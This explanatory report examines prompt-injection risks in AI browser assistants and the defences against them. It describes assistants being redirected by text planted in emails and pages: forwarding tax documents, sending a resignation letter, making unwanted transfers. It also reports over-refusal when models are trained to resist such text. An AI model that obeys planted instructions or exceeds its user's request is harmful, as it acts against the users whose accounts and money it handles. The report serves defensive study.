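# Can AI browser assistants be made safe for money and passwords?

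## How an AI browser assistant works and how a web page can redirect it

An AI browser assistant is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that reads web pages and acts in a browser for a user. Some assistants are built into a browser, and others are extensions. An assistant can, for example, open an airline's site, fill in the passenger's details and buy the ticket. It often works in accounts where the user is already logged in. Much of its usefulness comes from this access, since email, shopping, banking and work systems all require a login.

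The same arrangement creates a security weakness, the steering problem. An assistant has to read pages, emails and documents that strangers wrote, and what it reads can redirect what it does. An attacker puts text where an assistant is likely to read it, and the assistant may then follow the attacker instead of the user. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI likens the weakness to online scams and expects to be working on it for years.

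### One task, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the unread emails in an inbox. The assistant's software sends the model this request, along with standing instructions from the maker and a list of available actions: open an address, click, type, scroll, switch tabs. It also sends the page open in the browser, which it can send in several formats.

The page code, or HTML, is the text from which the browser draws the page. It is complete but long, and it can include words that never appear on the screen. The accessibility tree is a shorter outline that browsers prepare for the screen readers blind people use. It lists each button, link and text field with its label. A screenshot is a picture of the page, in which the model has to find things by their position. An assistant can combine these. Claude in Chrome, an extension from the AI company Anthropic, needs one browser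 permission to read the text of pages, another to click, type and take screenshots, and a third to learn the screen size so that its clicks land in the right place, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*. The assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser takes screenshots of the pages it visits, according to the support page *Browse with Copilot*.

The model chooses an action based on the request and the page. It writes a short command, equivalent to "click the first unread message", which an ordinary program carries out in the browser. The mail site receives the click much as it would from the user. When the message opens, the software captures the new page and sends it to the model, which chooses another action, such as scrolling down, going back or opening the next message. This repeats until the model writes the summary instead of another command. Some tasks take many rounds.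 McNeal (2026), in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*, reported that Jacob Bank, a vice-president of product at Google, had used Google's assistant to fill in a school-lottery form of more than ten pages.

The model receives the user's request together with text from the pages the assistant visits, and models do not reliably distinguish the instructions they should follow from those they should ignore. The assistant cannot ignore page text altogether, because web pages are full of legitimate directions, such as "choose a delivery slot" or "confirm your address to continue", that it must follow to complete a checkout.

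How closely the user watches the assistant varies. Microsoft displays each step as it happens, and the user can take control at any time. In the newer side panel of Claude in Chrome, Claude by default works continuously, reviews each action for safety and pauses when something needs approval. The extension can also run tasks on a schedule and keeps working while the user is in a different tab.

### The main products in late 2026

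Several products changed their names or disappeared between 2025 and the end of 2026, which matters to anyone reading the older tests and warnings.

In October 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a complete browser with an "agent mode" that could act for the user. It withdrew Atlas within a year, scheduling it to stop working on 9 August 2026 (OpenAI, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*). OpenAI still offers the function in other products. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) describes a browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app, which can log into accounts and download files, and a separate cloud browser that runs on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI also offers a Chrome extension that lets ChatGPT work in the user's own browser, including on sites where the user is already signed in (OpenAI, *Using your computer and browser*).

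Google's assistant, Gemini in Chrome, carries out tasks through a feature called auto browse. McNeal reported that the feature arrived in 2026 for subscribers to Google's more expensive AI plans, and that Google extended it in early December to the cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India. Auto browse also works in Chrome on Android phones. Sood (2026) reports in *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades* that it asks for confirmation before certain sensitive actions.

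Microsoft retired the Copilot Mode of its Edge browser in May 2026. Copilot Actions, the feature that acts on web pages, became Browse with Copilot, which Microsoft offered only to Microsoft 365 Premium subscribers in the United States, according to its *New updates to Edge across desktop and mobile* (2026). The same month, Edge for Business, the version for employers, gained a limited preview of this kind of browsing, according to Microsoft's *New in Edge for Business* (2026). By November, licensed customers could have Copilot Cowork, another Microsoft assistant, act across several pages from the Edge sidebar, according to the Chinese news report *微软Edge浏览器彻底变身！微软把AI深度融入* (凤凰网, 2026).

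In 2025, Anthropic expanded its browser extension, then called Claude for Chrome, from a research preview to a beta for subscribers to its Max plan. The extension is now called Claude in Chrome and comes with every paid plan. Perplexity, an AI search company, still calls its browser Comet. Cubbins (2026) reported in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason* that Comet's ability to control the browser has required "Computer credits" since September 2026, which has annoyed paying subscribers. Perplexity also faces a class action over whether Comet's setting for access to browsing history works, which Chen (2026) covered at the end of November in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*.

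### Logged-in sessions and the same-origin policy

After a user logs in, a website typically gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each later request. The site treats requests that carry the cookie as coming from the user, so it doesn't ask for the password each time. This logged-in session may last a few minutes at a bank or months at a shop. Anyone who has the cookie may be able to use the account, which is why OpenAI warned people leaving Atlas not to share cookie or session files with anyone they did not trust.

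An assistant that works in the user's own browser can inherit these sessions. Microsoft states that Copilot has access to cookies, so it will be signed in on any permitted site where the user is signed in. Copilot cannot access saved passwords, autofill data or the browser's wallet, but it can use an account without seeing the password. OpenAI's cloud browser similarly hides what the user types into the secure sign-in form from the model but saves cookies so that the user can return without logging in again, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* described a logged-out mode in which the assistant used none of the browser's existing cookies. In that mode, the assistant could read a public web page but could not open the user's mailbox unless the user signed in during the task.

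The same-origin policy, an older browser protection, stops one website from reading another's data. An origin is the combination of a page's protocol (such as https), host name and port number, so a mail site and a shop count as different origins. Code on the shop's page cannot read the mailbox in the next tab, even when the user is logged in to both sites in the same browser. The policy governs code from web pages, and an assistant weakens this protection when it reads in one tab and writes in another.

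### Direct and indirect prompt injection

A prompt is the text that a model receives as input. The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, by analogy with an older attack on databases. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types to the model, as when a customer gets a shop's chatbot to abandon the shop's rules. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker doesn't need to use the assistant. They put text, called a planted instruction, in a page, email or document, and it makes the assistant follow them instead of the user.

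Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in their 2023 paper *Not What You've Signed Up For*. They argued that once an application feeds a model text from outside, whoever writes that text can take control of the application remotely. They tested this on working products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. Bing Chat could not send emails or buy things, so a redirected chatbot had to work through the user, for instance by coaxing out personal details. The researchers also built trial applications that could read and send email, and in those the model sent messages that the user had not asked for. Browser assistants have since brought similar abilities to consumer products.

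In a hypothetical example from OpenAI, one of the user's unread emails comes from an attacker and contains a planted instruction. The assistant opens the email as part of its task, follows the instruction, and forwards the user's sensitive tax documents to an address the attacker controls.

The attack requires only that the attacker knows the user's email address, that the assistant can read and send mail, and that the user asks for something as ordinary as a summary. The attacker needs no password and no flaw in the browser's code, and the user does not have to click on a suspicious link. The same-origin policy does not apply, because the assistant reads and forwards the mail on the mail site itself, through a valid logged-in session. *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Srini Devadas, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute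 of Technology, as saying that if attackers can trick the assistant, "it is as if you were tricked".

Besides email, OpenAI lists attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, social media posts and web pages in general as places where attackers can plant instructions, and Anthropic adds advertisements. The user may not be able to see the planted text, because it can be in the page code but invisible on the screen. Using screenshots does not solve this problem. Nolan reported that the browser company Brave had found instructions planted in images that worked against Comet in 2025. In one of Brave's Comet findings, the user had to ask for a summary of the page for the attack to work, but in Fellou, a smaller AI browser, visiting the page was enough.

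### Four kinds of harm, and honest mistakes

The tax documents are an example of **a disclosed secret**. Once a private file, card number or password is disclosed, the user cannot take it back, though replacing the card or password limits the damage. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Atlas Shuts Down Aug. 9* mentions research called BioShocking, in which malicious web content led browsing assistants with access to logged-in accounts to expose credentials.

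An attacker can **misuse an account without seeing its password**, so keeping passwords away from the model does not prevent this kind of damage. OpenAI published a demonstration of an attack on Atlas that its own automated testing had found. The user asked for an out-of-office reply. While working on it, the assistant came across an email with a planted instruction, and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead of writing the reply. No secret left the mailbox, and all the harm came from what the assistant did in the user's name. OpenAI used the finding to strengthen Atlas's defences.

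**An unwanted purchase or transfer** requires only that the user be logged in to a shop or bank, or that the site have a card on file. OpenAI lists sending money among the possible results of a successful attack, and it had its automated attacker try to trigger bank transactions as well as emails. Microsoft advises people new to Browse with Copilot to avoid using it for banking, stock trading or anything involving credit card details. Both companies present these as warnings about what an assistant could do, not as reports of customer losses.

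The harm that takes longest to appear is **a change to account settings that later locks the user out**. An assistant can fill in a recovery address, a phone number for security codes or a list of trusted devices like any other form field. If a redirected assistant changes one of these, the user may notice nothing until the next login fails. Closing the browser or removing the assistant then does not undo the change. Many sites ask for the password again before accepting such a change, but this helps only if the assistant cannot supply it.

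Assistants also do damage when no attacker is involved. Microsoft lists "unintended actions", in which Copilot misreads a request or acts in a way the user did not expect, separately from prompt injection. An assistant might book a hotel for the wrong week or pay a bill twice. Such an error can look the same as an attack to the user. A spending limit can limit the damage from either, and so can a confirmation prompt, in which the assistant asks for the user's approval before a consequential action.

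Honest mistakes and attacks still need different tests. Honest mistakes aren't aimed at a particular result, and most wrong clicks do little harm, so it makes sense to measure how often they happen over many ordinary tasks. An attacker chooses the result, looks for the conditions under which the assistant fails, and can try the same attack on thousands of users. An assistant that completes nearly every ordinary task correctly may therefore still fail badly when someone is trying to redirect it. A fraudulent shop with a convincing page and a false price is a borderline case. An assistant that buys from it has followed the user's request but been deceived, as a person might be, and a defence that looks only for planted instructions would miss the fraud because the page contains none.

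## Why developers and security agencies call the problem unsolved

When OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote on X that prompt injection "remains a frontier, unsolved security problem". His post, which Nolan quoted, also listed the company's precautions, including systems that detect and block attacks and training that rewards the model for ignoring malicious instructions. He still expected adversaries to spend significant time and money trying to get past them.

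On 22 December 2025 OpenAI went further, writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that its nature makes deterministic guarantees "challenging". A deterministic guarantee is a promise that an attack will never succeed, rather than an estimate that it rarely will. OpenAI still expected to reduce the risk by finding attacks before outsiders do.

Anthropic took a similar position when it released its model Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. It called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" and wrote that no browser agent is immune. But it also aims to build agents that can handle high-value tasks without significant risk from such attacks, so it does not necessarily regard the weakness as permanent.

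On the day Atlas came out, Brave published *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, in which Chaikin and Sahib called indirect prompt injection "a systemic challenge" for all AI browsers. They concluded that letting an assistant act in the browser will be "inherently dangerous" until safety improves across the whole category. Brave competes with the companies it criticises, but the warning also applies to its own plans. Chaikin and Sahib had announced in *Agentic Browser Security* that Brave was developing an assistant that would book flights and complete purchases.

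The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises British organisations on computer security, reached the same conclusion. In a blog post published on 8 December 2025, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, its technical director for platforms research, named only as David C, argued that the weakness may never go away entirely. David C also told security teams to distrust any product whose seller claims to "stop" it.

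The assessment had not changed by mid-2026. Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that ranks prompt injection first among software risks for language models, called it an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI, according to Poireault's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026). The same month, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) still listed reliably separating instructions from data as a direction for research.

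OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial reason to play the weakness down, which makes their admissions more credible. But the admissions also lower what customers can expect, so the reasoning behind them matters too.

### The structural argument

The case for a lasting weakness rests on how language models work, and it can be set out in five steps:

1. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is supposed to work on as one stream of text.
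2. A browser assistant has to interpret the text of web pages, and often act on it, to be useful.
3. Whether the assistant should follow a piece of text depends on what the text means and on the circumstances. There is no mark on the text that an ordinary program could check instead.
4. The model therefore has to judge which text to follow, and it learned this judgement from a limited number of examples.
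5. So a model's refusal to be redirected is a learned tendency. It may be a strong one, but it comes without a guarantee.

The single stream matters because a standard model represents a word the same way whoever wrote it. The model's software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. "Send" gets the same numbers whether the user typed it or a stranger put it on a web page. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, compared published sets of developers' instructions with 50,000 messages from users. Depending on the model family, between 61.5% and 82.3% of the distinct tokens in the instructions also appeared in the messages. This overlap is expected because both collections are written mostly in ordinary language, but it means that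 vocabulary can't be used to tell them apart.

Developers label the parts of the stream by putting markers around web content or adding a note that tells the model to treat it as untrusted. The survey mentioned above calls such labels useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. One reason is that the markers are usually tokens themselves, so an attacker may be able to imitate them. Software can remove imitations before the page reaches the model, but the model can still fail to follow a genuine marker, because it has only learned to follow them most of the time.

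The weakness is hard to remove because an assistant can't work without interpreting pages. A traditional browser displays a page, whereas an assistant lets the page influence what it does next. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, argued that one could even call prompt injection "a feature, not a bug" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

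The claim that everything depends on meaning is the least obvious of the five. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the best illustration. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and mentions that the head of department has approved it. The email contains no hidden command. It matters whether the approval is real, but the email's wording is the same either way.

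One test used 4,200 pairs of invented business emails. The emails in each pair differed in a single clause, where the sender either asserted some authority for the assistant to act or made a neutral remark, such as that an automated reply would be fine. Two Meta detectors for planted instructions could barely tell the versions apart. On a scale where 0.5 equals guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.43 and 0.59. The right response also depended on what the user had asked for, so reading the email more carefully would not have been enough. The assistant should reply if the user had asked it to deal with routine confirmations, but not if the user had asked only for a summary. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, replied in about half of the cases where the user had asked only for a summary, even when the email contained the neutral remark.

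### Why databases have a fix

Security engineers have seen a similar problem before, called SQL injection. SQL is the language that most websites use to query their databases. Early sites often built a query by joining their own command to whatever the visitor had typed, such as an order number, and sent the result to the database as one piece of text. If the visitor typed valid SQL, the database could run it. Attackers used this to copy or change entire databases through an ordinary web form.

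A parameterised query removes the ambiguity. The site sends the command with an empty slot for the order number, and the database interprets the command without using the visitor's text. The database then puts the text into the slot as a value, which it can save or compare with stored order numbers but cannot run as a command. Nobody has to recognise malicious text for this to work, so it also protects against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

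This is possible because a database carries out commands and handles values with different operations. A language model has one operation, predicting the next token from all the tokens so far. David C concludes that the model contains no distinction between instructions and data for a defence to enforce. In his account, training a model to prioritise its instructions, marking some text as data and scanning for attacks all try to impose that distinction on a technology that lacks it.

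A database can keep outside text in a separate slot because it never needs to understand that text, but a browser assistant has to interpret a web page to summarise it, compare its prices or find the checkout button. A similar slot for web pages would work only if the model could understand the text fully without ever being swayed by it, and nobody knows how to build a model that is certain to do this.

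David C fears that companies will repeat the history of SQL injection if they add language models to most of their software before planning for prompt injection. Attackers have known about SQL injection for nearly 30 years. The attacks peaked around 2010, when many sites already relied on SQL but few had protected themselves, and it took a decade of breaches before better defaults made them rare.

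Pant and colleagues prefer a comparison with buffer overflows, in which a computer stores an attacker's data in memory and then runs it as program code. No single repair solved that problem either. Over roughly three decades, engineers added checks in programs, random memory layouts, processors that can mark memory as non-executable, and programming languages that prevent the error. This precedent is somewhat more encouraging because it shows that imperfect layers can add up to decent protection. But processors, like databases, were able to treat code and data differently once engineers decided they should.

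### The confused deputy

David C suggests that developers treat the model as a "confused deputy" instead of thinking of prompt injection as a kind of code injection. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), a study of similar failures in AI agents, cites a 1988 paper in which Norm Hardy used the term.

Hardy's deputy was a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can run. It had permission to write in a protected directory, where it kept its usage statistics, and users could tell it where to save their debugging output. One user gave the name of the system's billing file, which was in that directory. The user had no right to change the file, but the compiler used its own permission instead of the user's and overwrote the billing records.

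A browser assistant is in the same position as the compiler. It holds the user's logged-in sessions and, in effect, takes requests from anyone whose text it reads. Someone who writes a web page has no right to open the user's mailbox, but can use the page to ask the assistant, which does have that right, to open it.

The classic confused deputy problem can be fixed by requiring the user to hand over the right to write to a file along with the file's name, so that the compiler can't use its own permission by mistake. This fix relies on the program keeping track of whom each request comes from. *Silent Egress* (2026) describes how, with a language model, the uncertainty shifts from which party the deputy serves to what the user wanted. The assistant serves the user throughout, but if the user asks it to fetch a page and carry on from there, it cannot reliably distinguish the steps that belong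 to the request from those that come from the page.

David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and argues that developers should plan for this. When they connect a model to a tool, they should ask what an attacker could do with direct access to it. If the tool is a logged-in browser, the attacker could usually do anything the user can do without entering the password again.

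### No guarantee does not mean frequent failure

The five steps support the claim that no one can guarantee this attack will fail, but not the claims that it usually works or that no defence can ever work.

In an experiment by Pant and colleagues, two small open models refused every prompt injection, even though neither has any built-in separation of instructions from data. The researchers gave the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the role of a financial-services assistant with strict rules on what to refuse, then tried five familiar kinds of injection. The injected text still changed the length and tone of the replies. The researchers take this as a sign that the text reached the relevant part of the computation, but they concede that it does not count as a failure under their own definition.

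The lack of a guarantee matters more when more is at stake and attackers can try more often. People rely on spam filters without a guarantee because a missed message does little harm, but an unauthorized bank transfer can do much more. Low measured attack success rates are progress, but an attacker who can easily repeat an attack may not need a high rate. If an attack works on 1% of the 100,000 assistants that read it, 1,000 users are affected, and the attacker has had to write it only once. This is why Anthropic described the success rate of about 1% that it had reached against its own simulated attacker as a meaningful risk.

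David C writes that prompt injection may well never be mitigated in the way that SQL injection was, and OpenAI writes that a full solution is unlikely. These are expert forecasts, not proofs. Several researchers have tried to prove such claims.

### What the mathematical results prove

**Instructions and data in a shared representation.** Pant and colleagues first define a property that a secure model should have. Its decisions to refuse, use a tool or store something in memory may depend on what an untrusted text means, but not on how it is written. Formally, let *s* be the trusted instructions and *u* and *u′* be two untrusted texts with the same meaning. The model should then make each of these decisions with the same probability whether it reads *s* followed by *u* or *s* followed by *u′*.

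They then argue that no standard model can guarantee this from the inside, in three parts:

- A model cannot always work out where a text came from. If someone sees one of the model's internal states and has to guess whether it belongs to trusted or untrusted text, with each equally likely, the lowest achievable error rate is ½ × (1 − *TV*). *TV*, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two kinds of state look exactly alike and 1 when they never overlap. At a distance of 0.9, even the best guesser is wrong 5% of the time.
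- Untrusted text reaches the part of the model that makes decisions. It has to, because a model that gave the text no weight at all could not answer questions about it.
- There is no practical limit to the number of ways to express the same content, and training can cover only some of them. Correct behaviour on those examples does not establish correct behaviour on the rest.

The argument depends mostly on its last part, which supports a narrower conclusion than the word "impossible" suggests. It shows that training cannot certify a model, but not that every trained model fails on some text, although the proof's final step infers the second claim from the first. The property is also very strict, since a tiny change in the probability of a refusal would violate it even if no attacker could exploit the change. The paper's evidence that real models fail comes from earlier experiments, such as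 work from 2023 in which meaningless strings of characters made models comply with requests they would otherwise have refused.

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) studies "wrappers", programs that rewrite a prompt to make it safe before the model sees it. It proves that no wrapper can do all three of the following: treat similar prompts similarly, leave safe prompts unchanged, and make every prompt safe. The proof has been checked by computer in the language Lean.

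We can picture prompts as points on a map, with a border between the safe ones and the unsafe ones. The wrapper must leave every safe point where it is, however close it is to the border. Since it must also treat neighbouring points alike, it cannot move a point on the border far away, so some borderline prompts get through unchanged. If we also assume that the danger rises steeply enough beyond the border, some clearly unsafe prompts remain unsafe too.

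This theorem applies only to defences that rewrite the prompt. Bhatt and colleagues note that it does not cover training the model, changing its design, filters that block a prompt outright, checks on the model's output, or human review. Browser assistants use several of these, so the result is a reason for developers not to rely on rewriting alone.

A filter that inspects prompts and rejects harmful ones usually gets far less computing time than the model itself, because companies want it to be fast and cheap. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that a harmful prompt can then exist which the filter cannot distinguish from a harmless one, although the model still acts on it. The proof assumes that certain cryptographic puzzles, which take a known amount of time to solve, are as hard as cryptographers believe. It also uses a specially constructed model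 that behaves like the original on nearly all ordinary prompts. The result therefore rules out a guarantee that fast filters will work for every model, but it does not show how well a particular filter works with a particular assistant.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's result is the simplest, and probably the most relevant to money. Suppose an assistant sees exactly the same evidence in two situations. In one, the department head has approved a refund. In the other, an attacker has invented the approval. Because the assistant can't tell them apart, it pays with the same probability *p* in both, whatever rule it follows. Its chance of paying the attacker is *p*, and its chance of refusing the approved refund is 1 − *p*. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

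A smarter model would still lack the information it needs to tell the two situations apart. If the assistant can check the approval in a reliable record, it can distinguish them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they have not proved that such pairs exist in every product, which depends on what the assistant can verify and what the attacker can fake. They expect the ambiguity to become more common as assistants work with less supervision.

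### Building the separation into the model

The structural argument starts from models receiving all text as a single stream. A few research groups have responded by building models that also receive the source of each token.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) did this by changing the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens in the model. A token from the user's instructions keeps its normal list. When the same token comes from a document, the software first rotates the list by 90 degrees, as one might turn an arrow on a page. The model therefore receives different numbers for "send" in an instruction and "send" in a web page from the start. The software assigns the roles, so the page's author cannot change them. The researchers applied this to open models with roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and trained them on about 52,000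 ordinary tasks that included no attacks.

The change helped. The comparison was with standard models that had the same training and used markers around instructions and data. Averaged over the models, the results on four tests of indirect prompt injection were:

| Test | Attack success rate, standard model | Attack success rate, ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
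| StruQ, first set | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, second set | 45% | 36% |

The results behind the averages vary considerably. On the second StruQ set, the success rate of attacks on Qwen3 8B fell from 45.3% to 7.6%, while the rate for Llama 2 7B rose slightly. To check that the rotation was responsible, Zverev and colleagues gave the planted text the embeddings of instructions instead, and the model followed it almost twice as often.

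The researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens using one ASIDE model's internal states. It was right every time on their test prompts, beginning with the first layer. Information about where each token came from was therefore available to the model, but attacks still succeeded. The model still has to learn to reliably avoid following instructions that appear in data. Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as an early example of the separation their theorem calls for, but a design can fall outside the theorem and still be vulnerable.

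*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) goes further in the same direction. The application attaches an origin label to each token, and the model uses the label to suppress instructions from untrusted sources. The paper tested this on Llama 3 8B against two attack methods that had full access to the model's internals and refined each attack over 2,000 steps. It attributes the model's resistance to the fact that no wording can change the label. This removes one route for an attacker, but it may not remove all of them, since a text can keep its label and still mislead, as the email about the refund does.

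*Heads of Security* (2026) describes a method that shifts a model's attention between trusted and untrusted tokens. Attention determines how much each token influences the others. The method held up better than the alternatives when attackers had the same resources against each, but the paper does not rule out a successful attack by a capable and motivated adversary. It also notes that someone still has to decide which sources to trust and which instructions the user has authorised.

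For a browser assistant, that decision is hard to make in advance. If the software labels all web text as data that the model must never follow, the assistant may ignore "choose a delivery slot" and fail to complete the purchase. If the software lets the model follow instructions on a shop's page, the model may also follow instructions from anyone who can write on that page, including customers who leave reviews. ASIDE was designed for the simpler case of fixed roles, such as a mail program that treats every message as data. Its tests covered single requests, not long tasks on many sites.

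### Is it like a scam?

OpenAI's December 2025 post compares prompt injection to "scams and social engineering on the web". Social engineering means manipulating people into giving away secrets or money, and few people expect it to disappear. OpenAI hopes users will eventually trust an assistant as they would a colleague who is good at spotting tricks.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams misleading. People can learn to resist scams, which exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, misplaced trust and time pressure, but only developers can address prompt injection, which exploits a technical flaw in how language models process text. On this view, the comparison shifts responsibility to users, or at least suggests that it is acceptable for assistants to fall for tricks because people do too.

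Each side is right about a different kind of attack. Even an inattentive human secretary would not have sent the resignation letter in OpenAI's demonstration, because a secretary knows that a stranger's email is not an order from the boss. The technical flaw that The Decoder has in mind is the assistant's failure to tell the two apart. The comparison with scams is accurate for the false approval for a travel refund, which could fool a conscientious clerk for the same reason that it could fool an assistant.

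Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian predict that if developers get better at preventing crude attacks, deceptive ones will probably make up more of those that remain. That would make OpenAI's comparison more apt. There would still be an important difference of scale, because a fraudster who fools one clerk has to start again with the next, whereas an attack that works on one copy of an assistant may work on every other copy.

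The complaint about responsibility is only partly fair. Most of OpenAI's post describes what the company does to find attacks and train its models against them, though it ends with advice to users. The Decoder expects OpenAI to find a technical fix, while David C doubts that one exists inside the model. The comparison with fraud also implies that vigilance alone is not enough, though OpenAI does not spell this out. Besides hiring alert clerks, companies limit how much a clerk can pay out, require a second signature for large sums, and keep records so that they can reverse a payment.

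### The model and the system around it

Nearly all of this reasoning concerns the model, but a browser assistant also includes the software that carries out the model's commands, and that software can refuse them. Pant and colleagues state that their theorem does not apply when a separate program decides whether the assistant may use a tool. David C likewise advises developers to concentrate on safeguards that limit what the system can do and do not depend on a language model. He recommends a rule of thumb from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing. Under this rule, an assistant could not send the user's money while reading a stranger's email, because the stranger has no permission to send it.

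Limits of this kind can provide the guarantee that a model cannot. If a payment program rejects every transfer above £50 and the assistant cannot change that limit, the program will reject a transfer of £5,000 no matter how cleverly an attacker worded the text that the model read.

But the guarantee covers the amount of a transfer and not its purpose, so the program cannot check whether a £40 transfer is the one the user wanted. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's result about identical evidence applies to such a program as much as to a model, because it concerns any rule for deciding whether to act. They also point out that strict isolation makes an assistant ignore genuine approvals along with false ones, because it can never act on the contents of an email. A developer can lessen this problem by giving the system something to check, such as a signed approval, a trusted record or the user's answer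 to a question. But each check covers only some of the claims an attacker might invent, and asking the user makes the assistant less convenient.

David C advises organisations that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not be a good use for a language model.

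## Training models to ignore instructions planted in web pages

Developers can train a model further to make it more likely to ignore planted instructions. They mostly use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Anthropic puts planted instructions in simulated web pages and rewards Claude for recognising and refusing them, even when they sound official or urgent. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source, rewards them for finishing the user's task despite an attack, and retrains them on attacks that worked.

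### Ranking instructions by source

OpenAI ranks the messages a model receives by authority and calls this ranking the instruction hierarchy. The system message, which contains OpenAI's own rules, comes first. Next are messages from the developer who built a product on the model, then the user's messages, and finally "tool" messages, which contain whatever a tool returned, such as the text of a web page. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a maths tutor. The developer has told the model to help without giving away the answer, but the user asks for just the answer to an equation. A model that follows the hierarchy obeys the developer and starts explaining how to factor the equation.

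*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the rule more exactly. The model starts with every possible response and goes through the messages from the highest rank to the lowest, keeping only the responses that satisfy each message. If none of the remaining responses would satisfy a message, the model ignores that message.

Under this rule, an assistant can obey "choose a delivery slot" on a shop's page because the instruction is compatible with the user's request to buy groceries. But an instruction to forward tax documents can also be compatible with a request to summarise the inbox, since the assistant could do both. The ranking prevents the forwarding only if a higher-ranked message rules out actions the user did not ask for, and the model must then judge what the user's request covers.

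OpenAI researchers introduced the instruction hierarchy in 2024 with three levels and trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts between them. That July, the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested GPT-4o mini, an early model with this protection, and found that it did little to stop common prompt injections. Willison's *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini* quotes Rehberger's conclusion that system instructions were "still not a security boundary".

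### StruQ and SecAlign

Academic researchers developed a similar method, StruQ, around the same time; it is also the source of two of the tests in the ASIDE comparison. StruQ puts special tokens around the trusted instruction and the untrusted data, and a filter deletes any copies of those tokens from the data. The researchers trained the model on a mixture of clean examples and examples with planted instructions. This stopped simple, handwritten attacks, but attacks that a computer had refined over many attempts still got through.

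*SecAlign* (2024) kept the special tokens but used preference training to teach the model to favour responses that followed the trusted instruction over those that followed the planted one. In two tests, computer-refined attacks succeeded against undefended models 89% and 97% of the time. SecAlign cut the success rate to less than a quarter of what it was with StruQ, which *SecAlign* describes as a hint that secure models might be possible.

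Later work weakened that hope. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) pointed out that the low attack success rates for both methods came mainly from tests with one planted instruction, to print a fixed phrase. It retested the models with a wider range of tasks and with attacks adapted to the defences. Two months later, *May I have your Attention?* (2025) broke defences of this kind with attacks designed around the models' internal structure.

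Others have tried to strengthen the ranking itself. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) adds information inside the model's layers about where each token came from, because a mark added only at the input may lose its effect on the way through. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the hierarchy to five levels and treats violations of the top level as more serious than violations of lower ones.

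All these methods require access to the model itself. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) rejected them because its defence was meant to work with any model. A user or employer who buys a finished assistant has to rely on the training its developer chose.

### The cost in usefulness

A model can learn to resist attacks by refusing too much. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI designed training tasks to prevent this. Each task has a simple high-ranked instruction, such as to answer only yes or no, and a blank for a lower-ranked message. A second model without safety restrictions fills the blank with a message meant to make the first model break the instruction, testing and revising it a limited number of times. A short program then checks the first model's response. The researchers chose a program over a model as the judge because models in training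 can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes.

Some of the tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden. For example, the system message might say that a password is not confidential, and the model fails if it refuses to reveal it. A model trained without these tasks obeyed the higher-ranked instruction slightly more often, in 95.7% of cases instead of 94.1%. But its score for avoiding unnecessary refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness in safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. A browser assistant with the same tendency to refuse harmless requests might ignore the delivery-slot instruction or a genuine approval for a refund.

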